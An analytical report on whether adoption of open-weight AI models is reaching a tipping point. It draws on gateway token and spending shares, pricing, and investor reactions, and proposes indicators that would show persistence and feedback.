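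The share needed for a direct tip depends on the product. It is 34% when a is −2.7, 50% when a is −3 and 66% when a is −3.3. Thresholds in natural systems also vary with conditions, according to Abrams and colleagues. The stability of the Amazon rainforest depends on temperature, rainfall, the length and severity of the dry season, and the extent of deforestation, so no fixed value of any one factor marks the threshold.

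### A steep response without feedback

A share can also rise sharply because customers are very sensitive to differences between products. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses weekly OpenRouter data on 358 versions of AI models between February 2024 and October 2026 to estimate how a version's share of tokens depends on its capability, price and features such as speed. Capability is measured in standard deviations of the scores across the models on sale. The paper estimates that an advantage of one standard deviation multiplies a version's share about fifteenfold, relative to the alternatives outside the main set of models.

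Between early 2024 and May 2026, the capability gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight model fell from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations. In the paper's demand equation, narrowing the gap by that much raises the share of the "outside option" from 0.19 to 0.39.

So halving the gap doubles the share, but the equation has no term for how many other customers have chosen a model. In the small model above, this is the case where b = 0 and a rises from about −1.45 to −0.46. If the gap widened again by the same amount, the share would return to 0.19. If the gap instead narrowed by a further 0.17 standard deviations, the share would pass 50% without feedback.

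In the theory, the outside option is an open-weight model sold at cost, but in the data it consists of free services, models the researchers could not match to test scores, and a long tail of small models. Many paid open-weight models are in the main set instead, so the 0.39 does not measure how much customers use open-weight models.

The equation also cannot show that feedback is absent, because the researchers left feedback out of it. Their approach still explains a good deal without it. They predicted how fast leading versions lose share in twelve kinds of use, such as programming and translation. On average, the actual rate was 0.96 times the predicted one, with a 95% interval of 0.77 to 1.10. Translation was a clear exception, since they predicted a decline and found none. This is evidence about how new versions replace old ones, so customers might still influence each other's choice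 between open-weight and closed models.

Zhang and colleagues also found that after a change in the models on offer, half of the eventual shift in share takes about five and a half weeks. If a price cut were reversed, the share would stay high for a while, which could look like hysteresis, but almost nine-tenths of the effect would be gone after 16 weeks. Under true hysteresis, the share would stay high for as long as the higher price lasted.

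### Telling the patterns apart

The shape of a growth curve cannot separate these explanations, but they differ in other ways.

| Test | S-shaped diffusion | Steep response | Tipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does adoption make the product more attractive? | It speeds up adoption but does not change the final share | No | Yes, enough for growth to sustain itself |
| How many stable shares are possible under the same conditions? | One | One | Two or more |
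| What happens if conditions return to what they were? | The final share is the same as before | The old share returns | The new share remains |

The best evidence of feedback would be that customers become more willing to adopt when others do, while price and quality stay the same. This is hard to establish, because a price cut that reaches everyone at once also makes customers adopt together. The feedback must also be strong enough to tip the market. In the small model, feedback with b = 3 is considerable but too weak to do so.

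If a product had two stable market shares, similar groups of customers would settle at very different levels of use, with few groups in between. For example, most firms in one region might use the product while hardly any in another do, although it costs the same and works equally well in both. The comparison is convincing only if the groups are similar, since differences in law or in the work they do could produce the same result.

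Hysteresis can be observed only after a change is reversed, such as when a price rises after a cut, and customers have had time to respond. Even then, a product may keep its higher share because firms that paid to rebuild their software around it stay to avoid paying again, whatever other firms do. This would not attract new customers, so hysteresis is evidence of tipping only if there is also feedback.

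Passing 50% is not one of these tests, because a product can get there through ordinary diffusion or a series of price cuts, and a market with strong feedback can tip long before then. In the worked example, the jump begins at 21%. Pollock's *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* summarises an experiment in which a committed minority consistently overturned a group's established convention once it made up about 25% of the group. Critics dispute whether that figure applies to society at large. The critical share in the small model changes with the strength of the feedback and the appeal of the alternative, which is another reason for caution.

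## Whether adoption of open-weight models is tipping

Guillermo Rauch, Vercel's chief executive, has come close to claiming that adoption is tipping. On 22 August, when open-weight models processed a record 62% of the day's tokens on Vercel's gateway, he wrote that this was "very likely just the start", as Vaughan-Nichols reports. He reasoned that few large companies had adopted the models yet, and that developers still had to adapt coding tools and other software to work with any model. A day earlier, Cloutier and colleagues had called the previous two months "a breakout period for open source AI". They contrasted it with the excitement over DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, when, in their view, nobody used the model for economically valuable work.

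Neither statement is a full argument for a tipping point. Such an argument needs five premises:

1. Open-weight models stay close to the closed frontier.
2. They meet the required quality of most production work.
3. Firms switch to them when they do.
4. Each switch makes the next one more likely.
5. The shift does not reverse.

Open-weight models have stayed three to five months behind closed models on general indexes for most of 2026, but keeping the gap that small depends on a few companies continuing to publish their best weights. Open-weight models are good enough for much routine work, but it is less clear that such work makes up most production use, especially when weighted by value. Firms do switch to open-weight models, but not automatically. In 2025 they sent most of their tokens to closed models, even though open-weight models with the same scores cost almost 90% less.

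If only the first three premises are true, use of open-weight models can still grow quickly and exceed half of all tokens. But that use will depend on the models' price and quality, and will fall again if closed models become better value.

### How one switch could lead to another

More customers could make hosting cheaper, because a host with more requests can keep its chips busier and spread its engineering costs over more tokens. It can then charge less and attract more customers. Fireworks is large enough to benefit. Cloutier and colleagues put its volume at twice that of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

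Prices on Vercel's gateway show no sign of this effect. Open-weight token volume roughly doubled from June to July, and the average price per token fell by 13.6%. But Vercel calculates that the average would have stayed almost flat if customers had kept June's mix of models, so the drop came from customers moving to cheaper models. The comparison covers only one month and uses list prices, so hosts' costs may have fallen without affecting the figures. Closed developers also benefit from scale, and equal savings on both sides would not change which models are cheaper.

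Shared tools and fine-tuned versions may also reinforce adoption, because a popular model attracts developers who make it more useful to others. If this effect were driving production use, the model families with the most users should gain the most. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open-model adoption, lists Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek, Mistral and OpenAI as the ecosystem leaders, and Moonshot and Z.ai among the new entrants. But Moonshot and Z.ai accounted for more than 90% of July's growth in the open-weight share of spending on Vercel's gateway. According to Vercel, daily use of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 grew about fiftyfold in its first two weeks, which left little time to build tools around it.

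The newcomers could grow that fast because customers' existing software already accepted any model on the gateway. Rauch expects more tools to work this way. That would make it easier to adopt open-weight models, but also to go back to closed ones.

Staff skills could matter too, because engineers who have deployed one open-weight model should find the next one easier, and they take that experience with them when they change jobs. Developers' complaints about hosting and maintenance suggest there is plenty to learn. But the growth Vercel measures comes from customers who use models hosted by the companies that developed them, which takes almost no new skill.

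Some of what firms learn also helps closed models. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) describes an extensive experiment at the software company SmartBear to find out which prompts it could profitably send to open-weight models. A firm that has built such a test can use it on any new model, open or closed.

Kulp also quotes Scott Likens, chief AI engineer at the consulting firm PwC, who said in August that open-weight models were among the three topics clients raised most, but added, "I don't see it at scale at this point." Such interest can spread from firm to firm as executives hear what others are doing. Such imitation alone would produce ordinary S-shaped growth.

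Routing software could make open-weight models the default. Databricks offers a feature that selects a model for each coding task, and Microsoft has released a small model that routes requests between other models. A router set to choose the cheapest adequate model will send a lot of work to open-weight ones, even if nobody at the firm has decided to adopt them. But the router chooses on price and quality, not on how many other firms use a model, so it makes demand more sensitive to price and quality without making adoption self-reinforcing. If a closed developer offers a better deal, the router can send the work back immediately.

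Defaults may also favour closed models. Google's new Gemini agent picks a model for each job, but for now only from Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Patience argues that whoever chooses the model for a business owns the relationship with that customer, which gives companies that sell closed models a strong reason to build the routers themselves.

The most plausible feedback loop is through revenue. Sales pay for computing power, which produces better models, which bring in more sales. Moonshot's share of spending on Vercel's gateway quadrupled in July, but only to 2.3%, while Anthropic's was 65%. Closed developers benefit from the same cycle on a much larger scale, so the cycle could widen the gap instead of narrowing it.

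Open-weight developers also keep less of the money their models generate, because other companies can host the weights. Custom licences such as Kimi K3's let developers recover some of it from large hosts. A developer whose model sells well may keep the next one closed, as Alibaba did with its larger Qwen models, so commercial success could slow progress in the best open-weight models.

### What works against a lasting shift

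Users can switch models easily on Vercel's gateway, which helped open-weight models grow but also makes their gains easy to lose. In July, 81% of tokens ran on models that had not been on the gateway six months earlier. Cawley reports that by November, most traffic ran on models less than two months old. Open-weight developers therefore have to regain their share with each new generation of models.

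The investor Tunguz finds that, so far, each cluster of open-weight releases has raised the use of open-weight models on OpenRouter to a new plateau. In his snapshot, these models account for 69.1% of the tokens he could classify. The leading developers keep changing, from DeepSeek to MiniMax and Moonshot, and later to others including Xiaomi and Tencent. Similarly, Vercel (2026) observed in its first index that open models were gaining ground but that customers had "no loyalty to specific labs".

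The plateaus could mean that customers have come to prefer open-weight models as a class, or only that customers buy the best value each month and open-weight developers have kept supplying it.

Large companies may switch less readily. Tunguz predicts in *Model Release Exhaustion* that businesses will concentrate their spending on one or two suppliers and that once a model can do a high-value job, "the workload stays". If so, open-weight models would keep the work they already do. But closed models do most of the high-value work today, so they would benefit first.

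Firms can also use open-weight and closed models together. Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) reports that most applications with a million or more requests use at least 11 models. Markets tip more easily when choosing one product means giving up another, as when a computer buyer commits to one operating system. A firm that adds DeepSeek to sort documents can keep Claude for coding, and adding DeepSeek does not make Claude less useful to anyone else.

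Closed developers can respond with cheaper models. OpenAI's share of the gateway's tokens rose from 10.3% in June to 12.8% in July. GPT-5 Nano, its lowest-priced GPT-5 model, accounted for 85% of the extra tokens, and this growth in Nano use cut the average price of an OpenAI token by 42%. According to Kitson, Anthropic's customers also moved to a cheaper model in August, when Claude Fable 5's share of gateway spending fell from 13.2% to 4.9% and the share of the cheaper Claude Opus 5 grew to 22.5%.

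This creates a feedback that slows the shift, because the more business open-weight models take, the more pressure closed developers face to offer cheaper alternatives. Open-weight models could therefore lower what everyone pays for AI without adoption ever reaching a tipping point. Closed developers have not yet matched open-weight prices. GPT-5 Nano costs about a sixth of the gateway's average price per token, while DeepSeek V4 Flash costs about a sixteenth.

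Better closed models also attract new spending. GPT-6 Astra launched on the gateway on 3 September at twice the price per token of GPT-5.6 Sol. It made up a third of spending on OpenAI models two days later, and 7.7% of all spending on the gateway over its first 12 days. Customers who had been moving work to cheaper models over the summer were still willing to pay for more capability.

According to Mozilla, both open-weight and closed models can do tasks that take a human expert up to about eight hours, but only closed models can do tasks that take eight to 12 hours. These limits are for a 50% success rate, which is too low for most production work. If both kinds of model keep improving at the same pace, open-weight models will keep taking over older work, while the newest work will require closed models for a few months.

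### The log-odds of Vercel's token share

Vercel's monthly figures allow a rough test of whether adoption has followed an ordinary growth curve. If s is the open-weight share of tokens, then:

log-odds = ln(s ÷ (1 − s))

Under steady S-shaped growth, the log-odds rise by the same amount every month. An increase of 0.6, for example, takes a share from 10% to 17%, or from 50% to 65%.

| Period (2026 unless marked) | Token share | Rise in log-odds per month | Open-weight releases |
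|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to April | 7% to 11% | 0.12 | Kimi K2.5 in January; Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 in April |
| April to June | 11% to 29% | 0.60 | GLM-5.2 in mid-June |
| June to July | 29% to 36% | 0.32 | Kimi K3 in mid-July |
| July to August | 36% to 56% | 0.82 | first full month of Kimi K3 |

The rate was not constant. With the later figure of 13% for April, the first two rates become 0.17 and 0.50, which is still a threefold increase. Rounding in the published shares is too small to explain the differences.

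Bass's diffusion model with fixed innovation and imitation rates (p and q) does not fit either. In that model, the log-odds rise each month by q + p/F, where F is the fraction of eventual buyers who have already bought. This amount can only shrink as F grows, but on the gateway the monthly rises became larger. So something changed during the year, possibly the models on sale, their prices, the mix of customers or the strength of any feedback.

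New model releases explain much of the timing of the open-weight increase. DeepSeek had less than 1% of the gateway's tokens in April, the month it released V4, and 22.6% in June. Its gain of nearly 22 points was larger than the total open-weight increase of 18 points. The combined share of Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai fell from about 10% to about 6%, but their token count hardly changed because the gateway's total volume grew by about 55%.

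This is evidence against a strong general feedback effect in the spring. If adoption of one open-weight model had made all such models more attractive, DeepSeek's success should have helped the other three developers too. Instead, DeepSeek's very cheap product grew while the others stayed flat.

July's smaller rise also fits the release dates. Kimi K3 was available for only half of the month, and its daily volume tripled between its launch week and the last week of July, so most of its effect would appear in August. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a shift takes about five and a half weeks to get halfway, which suggests a similar delay.

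Much of July's increase in the open-weight share came from Google's decline, as its share of tokens fell from 24% to 10.7%. Without Google's tokens in either month, the open-weight share rises only from 38% to 40%, so open-weight models gained very little on the other closed developers.

The August rise is harder to interpret. It was the largest of the year in log-odds and came when Kimi K3 was fully available, as expected if model releases drive adoption. But feedback has its greatest effect when the share is near 50%, so strong feedback could have produced the same jump. One month of data is not enough to distinguish the two explanations. A few very large customers could also have caused part of the rise, because the figures measure tokens rather than the number of firms.

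Growth continued in the autumn. In October, heise online reported a share of more than 70%. If that was September's average, the log-odds rose by at least 0.6, which is slower than in August but still fast.

In the Databricks figures, the open-weight share rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November, or by about 0.43 a month in log-odds (Blake, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*). The share among Vercel's customers had also started near 7.3% in December, but it then rose by only 0.12 a month in log-odds.

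If a group's own level of adoption determined how fast it adopted further, adoption should have grown at more similar rates in two groups that both started at 7%. The main difference may be that Databricks' customers had much better open-weight models to choose from by July. But the two groups are not alike, and some feedback could work across the whole industry. For example, tools built for Vercel's customers in the spring might have helped Databricks' customers in the summer.

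### Kimi K3's new traffic and Fable 5's return

Vercel describes the demand for Kimi K3 as "new rather than diverted". Total Kimi volume more than quadrupled in July, and K3 accounted for 82% of it by the last week. Use of the older Kimi models fell only slightly, so K3 did not grow mainly by replacing them.

This does not show that the work was new to AI, or even to the gateway. Vercel compared K3 only with other Kimi models, so customers may have moved the work to K3 from Claude, GPT or DeepSeek. Tokens from closed models grew by about 43% in the same month, so there was no general move away from them, but individual firms could still have switched.

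The increase also looks smaller when measured in requests, because each K3 request used about 12 times as many tokens as a Kimi K2.5 request. If requests to the older models were all about the size of K2.5's, K3 would have handled only a quarter to a third as many requests as those models did at the start of July. A modest number of long agent tasks could have produced most of the new token volume.

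If the traffic was new work, it is evidence against the view that firms are abandoning closed models one after another. Open-weight models can gain share when customers use them for more of their new work and leave existing systems unchanged. That could still lead to a tipping point if the new work made further adoption easier, but the K3 figures do not show that it did.

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 is closer to an experiment on whether customers return after a forced change. Anthropic withdrew the model in June, three days after releasing it, when customers were sending it 22 requests for every 100 they sent to Claude Opus 4.8. After the model came back on 1 July, its daily volume returned almost exactly to the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams that used it that month were new to it.

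Vercel concludes that the work returned but came from different customers, and that nothing on the gateway locks customers in. The recovery suggests that the 19-day interruption did no lasting damage to demand for the model. Strong lock-in would have made it hard to replace customers who had found a substitute.

The finding about new customers is much weaker evidence. Few teams had managed to try Fable 5 in its first days on sale, so most of its users in July would have been new even without a suspension. All the original teams could have returned and still made up only a tenth of the total, if each team used the model much less than the early adopters had. The figures also cover a single closed model, whose customers could use other Claude models in the meantime. They provide little evidence about a firm that has moved its work to an open-weight model and built its own servers to run it.

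### A lasting division by task

The main alternative to the tipping account is that open-weight models will take most of the volume while closed models keep most of the spending. Vercel argues that DeepSeek and Opus "were never competing" because buyers first decide what kind of model a task needs, then choose among models of that kind by price.

Falconer (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better*, makes a similar argument from the history of computing. Linux and Windows, and later Android and iOS, all succeeded because they served different markets, though people had presented each pair as a fight only one could survive. Falconer, who works for the data company Confluent, expects AI models to follow this pattern.

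The spending figures fit this account in several respects. Anthropic kept more than 60% of gateway spending while most of the tokens shifted to open-weight models. Its tokens also became relatively more expensive, going from 3.4 times the average price of all other developers' tokens in June to 4.4 times in July. If cheap open-weight models had been close substitutes for Claude, Anthropic would have struggled to keep its customers at that price.

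The strongest objection is that the open-weight share of spending rose from just under 4% in June to 8.6% in July and 14% in August. Total spending on the gateway grew by 37% in July, so spending on open-weight models roughly tripled in one month. In log-odds, their share of spending rose by about 0.8 in July, much faster than their share of tokens, and by another 0.55 in August.

July's increase came from GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which are far from the cheapest open-weight models, so customers wanted more than the lowest price. Vercel calls them the first open-weight models to handle a meaningful share of the work that previously went only to closed developers. This is evidence against a fixed boundary between open-weight and closed models.

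Defenders of the division account can reply that a division remains because closed models move on to harder tasks as open-weight models take over the work closed models did six months ago. So far, closed developers other than Anthropic have taken most of the losses. The combined spend share of the four largest American developers fell from 95% in June to 89% in July, mainly because Google's share fell, while Anthropic's rose. In August, Anthropic lost about one percentage point while open-weight models gained more than five.

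But closed developers' large majority of spending is weaker evidence for a lasting division than it first appears, because they would keep most of the spending for some time even if a lot of their work moved to open-weight models. GLM-5.2 costs about a fifth as much as Claude Opus 4.8. Closed developers received 86% of spending in August. If customers had moved half of the work this paid for to open-weight models at a fifth of the price, open-weight models would have received about 34% of the smaller total and closed models 66%.

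## Which indicators would show that the point has been crossed

Rising shares of tokens and spending show that use of open-weight models is growing. A claim that adoption has tipped also needs evidence that their share stays high after closed models become better value, and that adoption by some firms makes others more willing to adopt. Seven indicators would help, and investors' reactions to new models provide some indirect evidence. Nobody has established thresholds for any of these, so the ones proposed below are judgments.

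### Three weak signs

An open-weight majority of tokens on one gateway is weak evidence that the point has been crossed, because shares differ widely between gateways. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI processed 23% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of 20 July 2026. On Vercel's gateway, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI alone had about 53% that month. The four companies' share on OpenRouter had fallen from 64% in January 2025, but their weekly volume there had risen almost fortyfold, from 0.34 trillion tokens to 13.2 trillion.

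Download counts are no better as an indicator. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites Meta's 2024 announcement of nearly 350 million downloads of its Llama models. More than a year later, closed developers still received most of American companies' API spending, by Menlo Ventures' estimate.

An open-weight model that tops a benchmark usually doesn't stay there long enough to matter. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in July that the lead on LMArena, where people choose between anonymous answers, had changed hands 21 times in 39 months. Moonshot's Kimi K3 took first place in a front-end coding ranking that month. Within days, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which passed Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's general index, and Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand for Kimi K3.

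### Spending and high-stakes work

Open-weight models' share of spending is the best single measure of how much paid work has moved to them. A reasonable threshold is one third of spending in two independent data series. As calculated earlier, the share would reach roughly that level if half the work that customers were paying closed developers to do in August moved to open-weight models. On Vercel's gateway, the share was 14% in August, and the token share that heise online reported in October implies about 23%. Databricks compares open-weight and proprietary models by tokens but not by spending, so there is no second spending series.

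Open-weight models' share of spending can rise without any extra use if their developers raise prices, and some have. According to 凤凰网, Zhipu raised its API prices by 67% to 100% with GLM-5 in February, and DeepSeek began charging double for its flagship at peak hours in July. If all open-weight prices doubled and nobody changed models, a 14% share of spending would become 25%.

The second indicator is the open-weight share of spending on coding agents, back-office agents and app generation, the uses in which Vercel considers mistakes most harmful. One third is again a reasonable threshold. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index — August 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone had at least 72% of spending on each use in June and more than 80% on coding agents in July, so open-weight models were still below the threshold in the summer. This indicator can mislead because coding agents also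 do a lot of easy work. A count of the code changes that engineers accepted, sorted by the model that wrote them, would be more informative.

Passing both thresholds would show substantial growth, including in work that closed models now dominate, but not tipping.

### Whether the share survives a better closed model

The third indicator directly tests whether open-weight models keep their share after closed models become better value. It compares their share before that change with their share 16 weeks later, when, by Zhang and colleagues' estimate, almost nine-tenths of customers' response should be complete. If open-weight models kept at least nine-tenths of their earlier share when price and quality alone predicted a clear fall, that would be strong evidence of persistence.

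The closed releases of 2026 do not provide a clean test, because Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash also became available in the same months. Opus 5 came out in July, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra followed in early September, yet the open-weight share of Vercel's tokens rose from 36% in July to over 70% by October.

A change in value for money may be a better indicator. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) compares models' capability scores with their estimated cost per task to find the strongest model at each budget, from 1% to 300% of GPT-5's cost. An open-weight model was the strongest at 41% of these budgets at the end of June, but at 3% by the end of October.

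The open-weight share more than doubled, although it should have begun to fall if customers responded only to this kind of value and closed models regained the lead early in the period. Customers may be slow to switch, or Village's score may not measure what gateway customers want. The calculation also assigns a budget to the closed model even if an open-weight one is only slightly worse, so the drop from 41% to 3% may exaggerate the change in customers' choices. If the open-weight share is still near 70% in late February 2027, sixteen weeks after the end of October, slow switching will no longer be a good explanation. However, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo have since improved the open-weight options, which makes this test less conclusive.

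Open-weight models could also keep their share without the tipping point having been crossed. Tunguz expects each new frontier release to move less of the market than the last, because existing models are already good enough for many jobs. Customers satisfied with an open-weight model would then ignore a better closed one, whatever other firms did.

The fourth indicator is what proportion of the firms that move a job to an open-weight model later move it back. The shift would count as persistent if fewer than one in ten returned within six months, even after a closed model became the better deal. Nobody publishes this figure. Taboga mentions the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars, but one firm's departure is little evidence of how many return.

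The closest data are Vercel's figures on what teams paid per token in June and July. A quarter of the teams paid at least 20% more in July, and these were typically teams that had been paying less than average. Some may have gone back to closed models, and others may have moved from DeepSeek to the much more expensive Kimi K3. Part of the pattern could also be chance, since a team with unusually low costs one month will tend to have more ordinary costs the next.

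If few firms switch back, that alone does not show tipping, because firms may stay only to avoid the cost of moving again. Tipping also requires that adoption by some firms makes others more likely to adopt.

### Defaults and revenue

The fifth indicator, the default model in new projects, could reveal whether existing use leads to more use, because developers often start with whatever their colleagues, tools and tutorials use. If most new projects started with an open-weight model, that would show growth but not what caused it. Evidence of feedback would be that firms whose peers already use open-weight models choose them more often than similar firms whose peers don't, when both face the same prices and quality.

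There are no figures for this. Tunguz reports that more of the start-ups in his portfolio now default to smaller, fine-tuned or open models, but he gives no number, and start-ups are unusually free to choose. Defaults may also be short-lived. The half-life that Cawley reports for Vercel's gateway implies that a model's use halves every six weeks, which would leave about 5% after six months. A survey would therefore need to ask whether projects keep choosing open-weight models when they switch models.

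The sixth indicator is the revenue of open-weight developers and hosts, which would show whether adoption is funding better models and cheaper hosting. A reasonable threshold would be revenue equal to a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined, or about $3 billion a quarter, and growing faster than theirs. According to Taboga, Moonshot had annual recurring revenue of $300 million in June, or $75 million a quarter. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was about 155 times as much. Moonshot's figure is from before Kimi K3 and has probably risen since. No total exists for the other open-weight developers and hosts.

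It matters who receives the money, because a host's revenue can pay for more chips but does not necessarily reach the developer who has to train the next model. Gateway revenue is a poor measure of either host or developer revenue. According to Sacra's *AI Gateway Market Splits Into Three*, OpenRouter takes a fee of roughly 5% of what customers spend on tokens, so cheap open-weight models can increase its volume while reducing its revenue per token. It also collects the fee on closed models.

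### Closed developers' prices and margins

Patience argues that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price." Competition between hosts pushes the price of a published model towards the cost of renting the chips. A closed developer can then charge only for what its model does better. In the notation used earlier for the cost of failures, a customer will choose the closed model as long as:

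c₂ ≤ c₁ + (p₂ − p₁)L

If closed-model developers cut prices to keep their customers, their profit margins would fall before their market shares did. Suppose an open-weight model costs $6.12 per task and a failure costs $100. If the closed model succeeds 5 percentage points more often, its developer can charge up to $11.12 per task. If a new open-weight model cuts that advantage to 2 points at the same price, the limit falls to $8.12. A developer that had been charging $11 could cut its price to $8 and keep every customer, but if the task costs $6 to run, its profit per task would fall from $5 to $2.

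The seventh indicator is therefore closed developers' prices and gross margins, the part of their revenue left after the cost of running the models. If these developers cut flagship prices by at least 30% after a strong open-weight release, and their margins then fell for two quarters, that would be evidence for Patience's view. It would not be evidence of tipping, since such cuts help closed developers keep their customers.

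So far, flagship prices do not fit the pattern. GPT-6 Astra launched in September, less than two months after Kimi K3, at twice the price per token of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% in June 2025, as 凤凰网 describes, but it did so after a closed competitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, offered similar performance at a quarter of the price.

The discount on the strongest open-weight models has also shrunk. The table uses API prices that Taboga collected, in dollars per million tokens.

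| Date | Open-weight model | Input / output | Closed model | Input / output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | $0.55 / $2.19 | o1-preview | $15 / $60 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | $3 / $15 | Claude Fable 5 | $10 / $50 |

In 2025 the closed model cost 27 times as much as the open-weight one, and in 2026 a little over three times as much. The difference in the cost of finished work in 2026 was smaller still because Kimi K3 uses many tokens. Running the full Intelligence Index cost $2,437 with Kimi K3, $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 with Fable 5. Closed developers also compete at lower prices. The same tests cost $640 with xAI's closed Grok 4.5 and $712 with the open-weight GLM-5.2.

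The average price customers pay is a misleading measure of this pressure. On Vercel's gateway, it fell by 13.6% in July and another 23.2% in August, according to Kitson, or about 34% over the two months. But July's fall came from customers choosing cheaper models, so it isn't evidence that any developer cut its prices.

Margins are also hard to interpret. Patience reports that Anthropic told investors it had an adjusted operating margin of 11% in the third quarter. Fortune, citing the company's November filing, reports an unadjusted operating loss of $567 million for the same quarter, which Anthropic blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. About a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from two customers, so one renegotiated contract could noticeably change its margin. None of these figures isolates the effect of open-weight models.

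### What investors expect

A company's share price depends on the profit investors expect it to make, which is roughly:

expected profit = market size × market share × profit margin

A fall in share prices after an open-weight release could mean that investors expect a closed developer to lose customers, or that they expect it to keep them but charge less. Share prices react only to surprises, so they may change little if investors already expected wide adoption.

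Taboga, who works at Italy's central bank, compares market movements around the releases of DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3. The study measures the change in closing prices from 24 to 27 January 2025 for R1 and from 15 to 17 July 2026 for Kimi K3. The R1 dates fall after the model's release because the market took several days to react.

| Index or company | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
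| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Zhipu | not available | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | not available | −17.1% |
| OpenAI (futures) | not available | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | not available | −1.8% |

In Taboga's interpretation, R1 made investors doubt how many chips AI would need, because DeepSeek reported very low training costs. Kimi K3 was priced closer to closed models, so it mainly looked like one more strong supplier. Shares in Zhipu and MiniMax, which sell similar models and have few other businesses, fell the most. Alibaba also publishes open-weight models, but it has a cloud service and many existing customers, and its shares hardly moved.

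These losses are mild evidence that investors did not expect a tipping point. If they had thought that one successful open-weight model would make the whole class more attractive, Zhipu and MiniMax should have gained from Kimi K3. Investors seem to have treated Kimi K3 mainly as a competitor to the two companies. Anthropic's futures fell less than the Nasdaq 100, which does not suggest that investors expected its customers to leave.

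The evidence is weak, however. Both periods fell in earnings seasons, and the second also included a wider drop in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. The study does not adjust for these events. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares, so their figures come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where trading may be thin.

Björkegren looked for a broader pattern in US government bonds, using 47 model releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 open-weight and 24 closed. Björkegren tracked bond yields, the interest rates investors earn, from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after. Many of these periods overlapped, so Björkegren used a regression to estimate the average daily change in yields around each kind of release, relative to the general trend, and then added up these changes.

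Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) around releases of closed models and rose by 11 to 15 around releases of open-weight ones. The evidence for the difference of 27 to 30 basis points is strong (p < 0.01), but the evidence for the rise around open-weight releases alone is weaker (p = 0.04 to 0.08). The results for share prices were not clear.

One possible explanation is that open-weight models let more firms build their own AI systems, so investors expect more borrowing, which raises interest rates. That would mean investors expect wider adoption. But yields could also reflect beliefs about economic growth or catastrophic risk, or other news that coincided with the releases. If investors were revising their forecasts of adoption, stronger models should have moved yields more, but Björkegren found no meaningful difference by a model's score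 or its distance from the frontier. The sample also leaves out Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax, which have driven much of the growth in 2026.

Investors' beliefs would be a more informative indicator if closed developers' shares repeatedly fell much further than the technology sector after open-weight releases, while the shares of open-weight developers and hosts rose. Anthropic's planned stock market listing would make this easier to measure.

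### The indicators as of December 2026

| Indicator | Proposed threshold | Latest reading | Status | What meeting it would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend share | One third in two independent series | 14% on Vercel in August; about 23% implied for October | Not met | Growth |
| High-stakes and coding work | One third of spending in each use | At most 28% in June; under 20% for coding agents in July | Not met | Growth in demanding work |
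| Share after closed models become better value | At least nine-tenths kept after 16 weeks | Over 70% of Vercel's tokens in October; too early to judge | Unknown | Persistence |
| Firms returning to closed models | Fewer than one in ten within six months | No figures | Unknown | Persistence |
| Default in new projects | A majority, and more where similar firms already use open-weight models | No figures | Unknown | Feedback |
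| Revenue of open-weight developers and hosts | $3 billion a quarter, growing faster than closed developers' revenue | Moonshot at $75 million a quarter in June; no total | Unknown | Money for a feedback loop |
| Closed developers' prices and margins | Flagship prices cut by 30%, then two quarters of falling margins | GPT-6 Astra launched at double its predecessor's price in September | Not met | Price pressure without tipping |
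| Investors' beliefs (indirect) | Repeated large falls for closed developers and gains for open-weight ones | The reverse after Kimi K3, from one short period | Not met | Expected adoption or lower prices |

All the indicators of persistence and feedback are unknown. The most useful missing data would track the same firms for at least six months and record which jobs they moved to open-weight models, which they moved back, and what the alternatives cost at the time. The sample would need to include firms that buy directly from closed developers, which gateway data omit. Gateways could still begin this tracking. Vercel already compares the same teams' model choices from month to month, and since 20 July Databricks has tracked which suppliers each active company uses.
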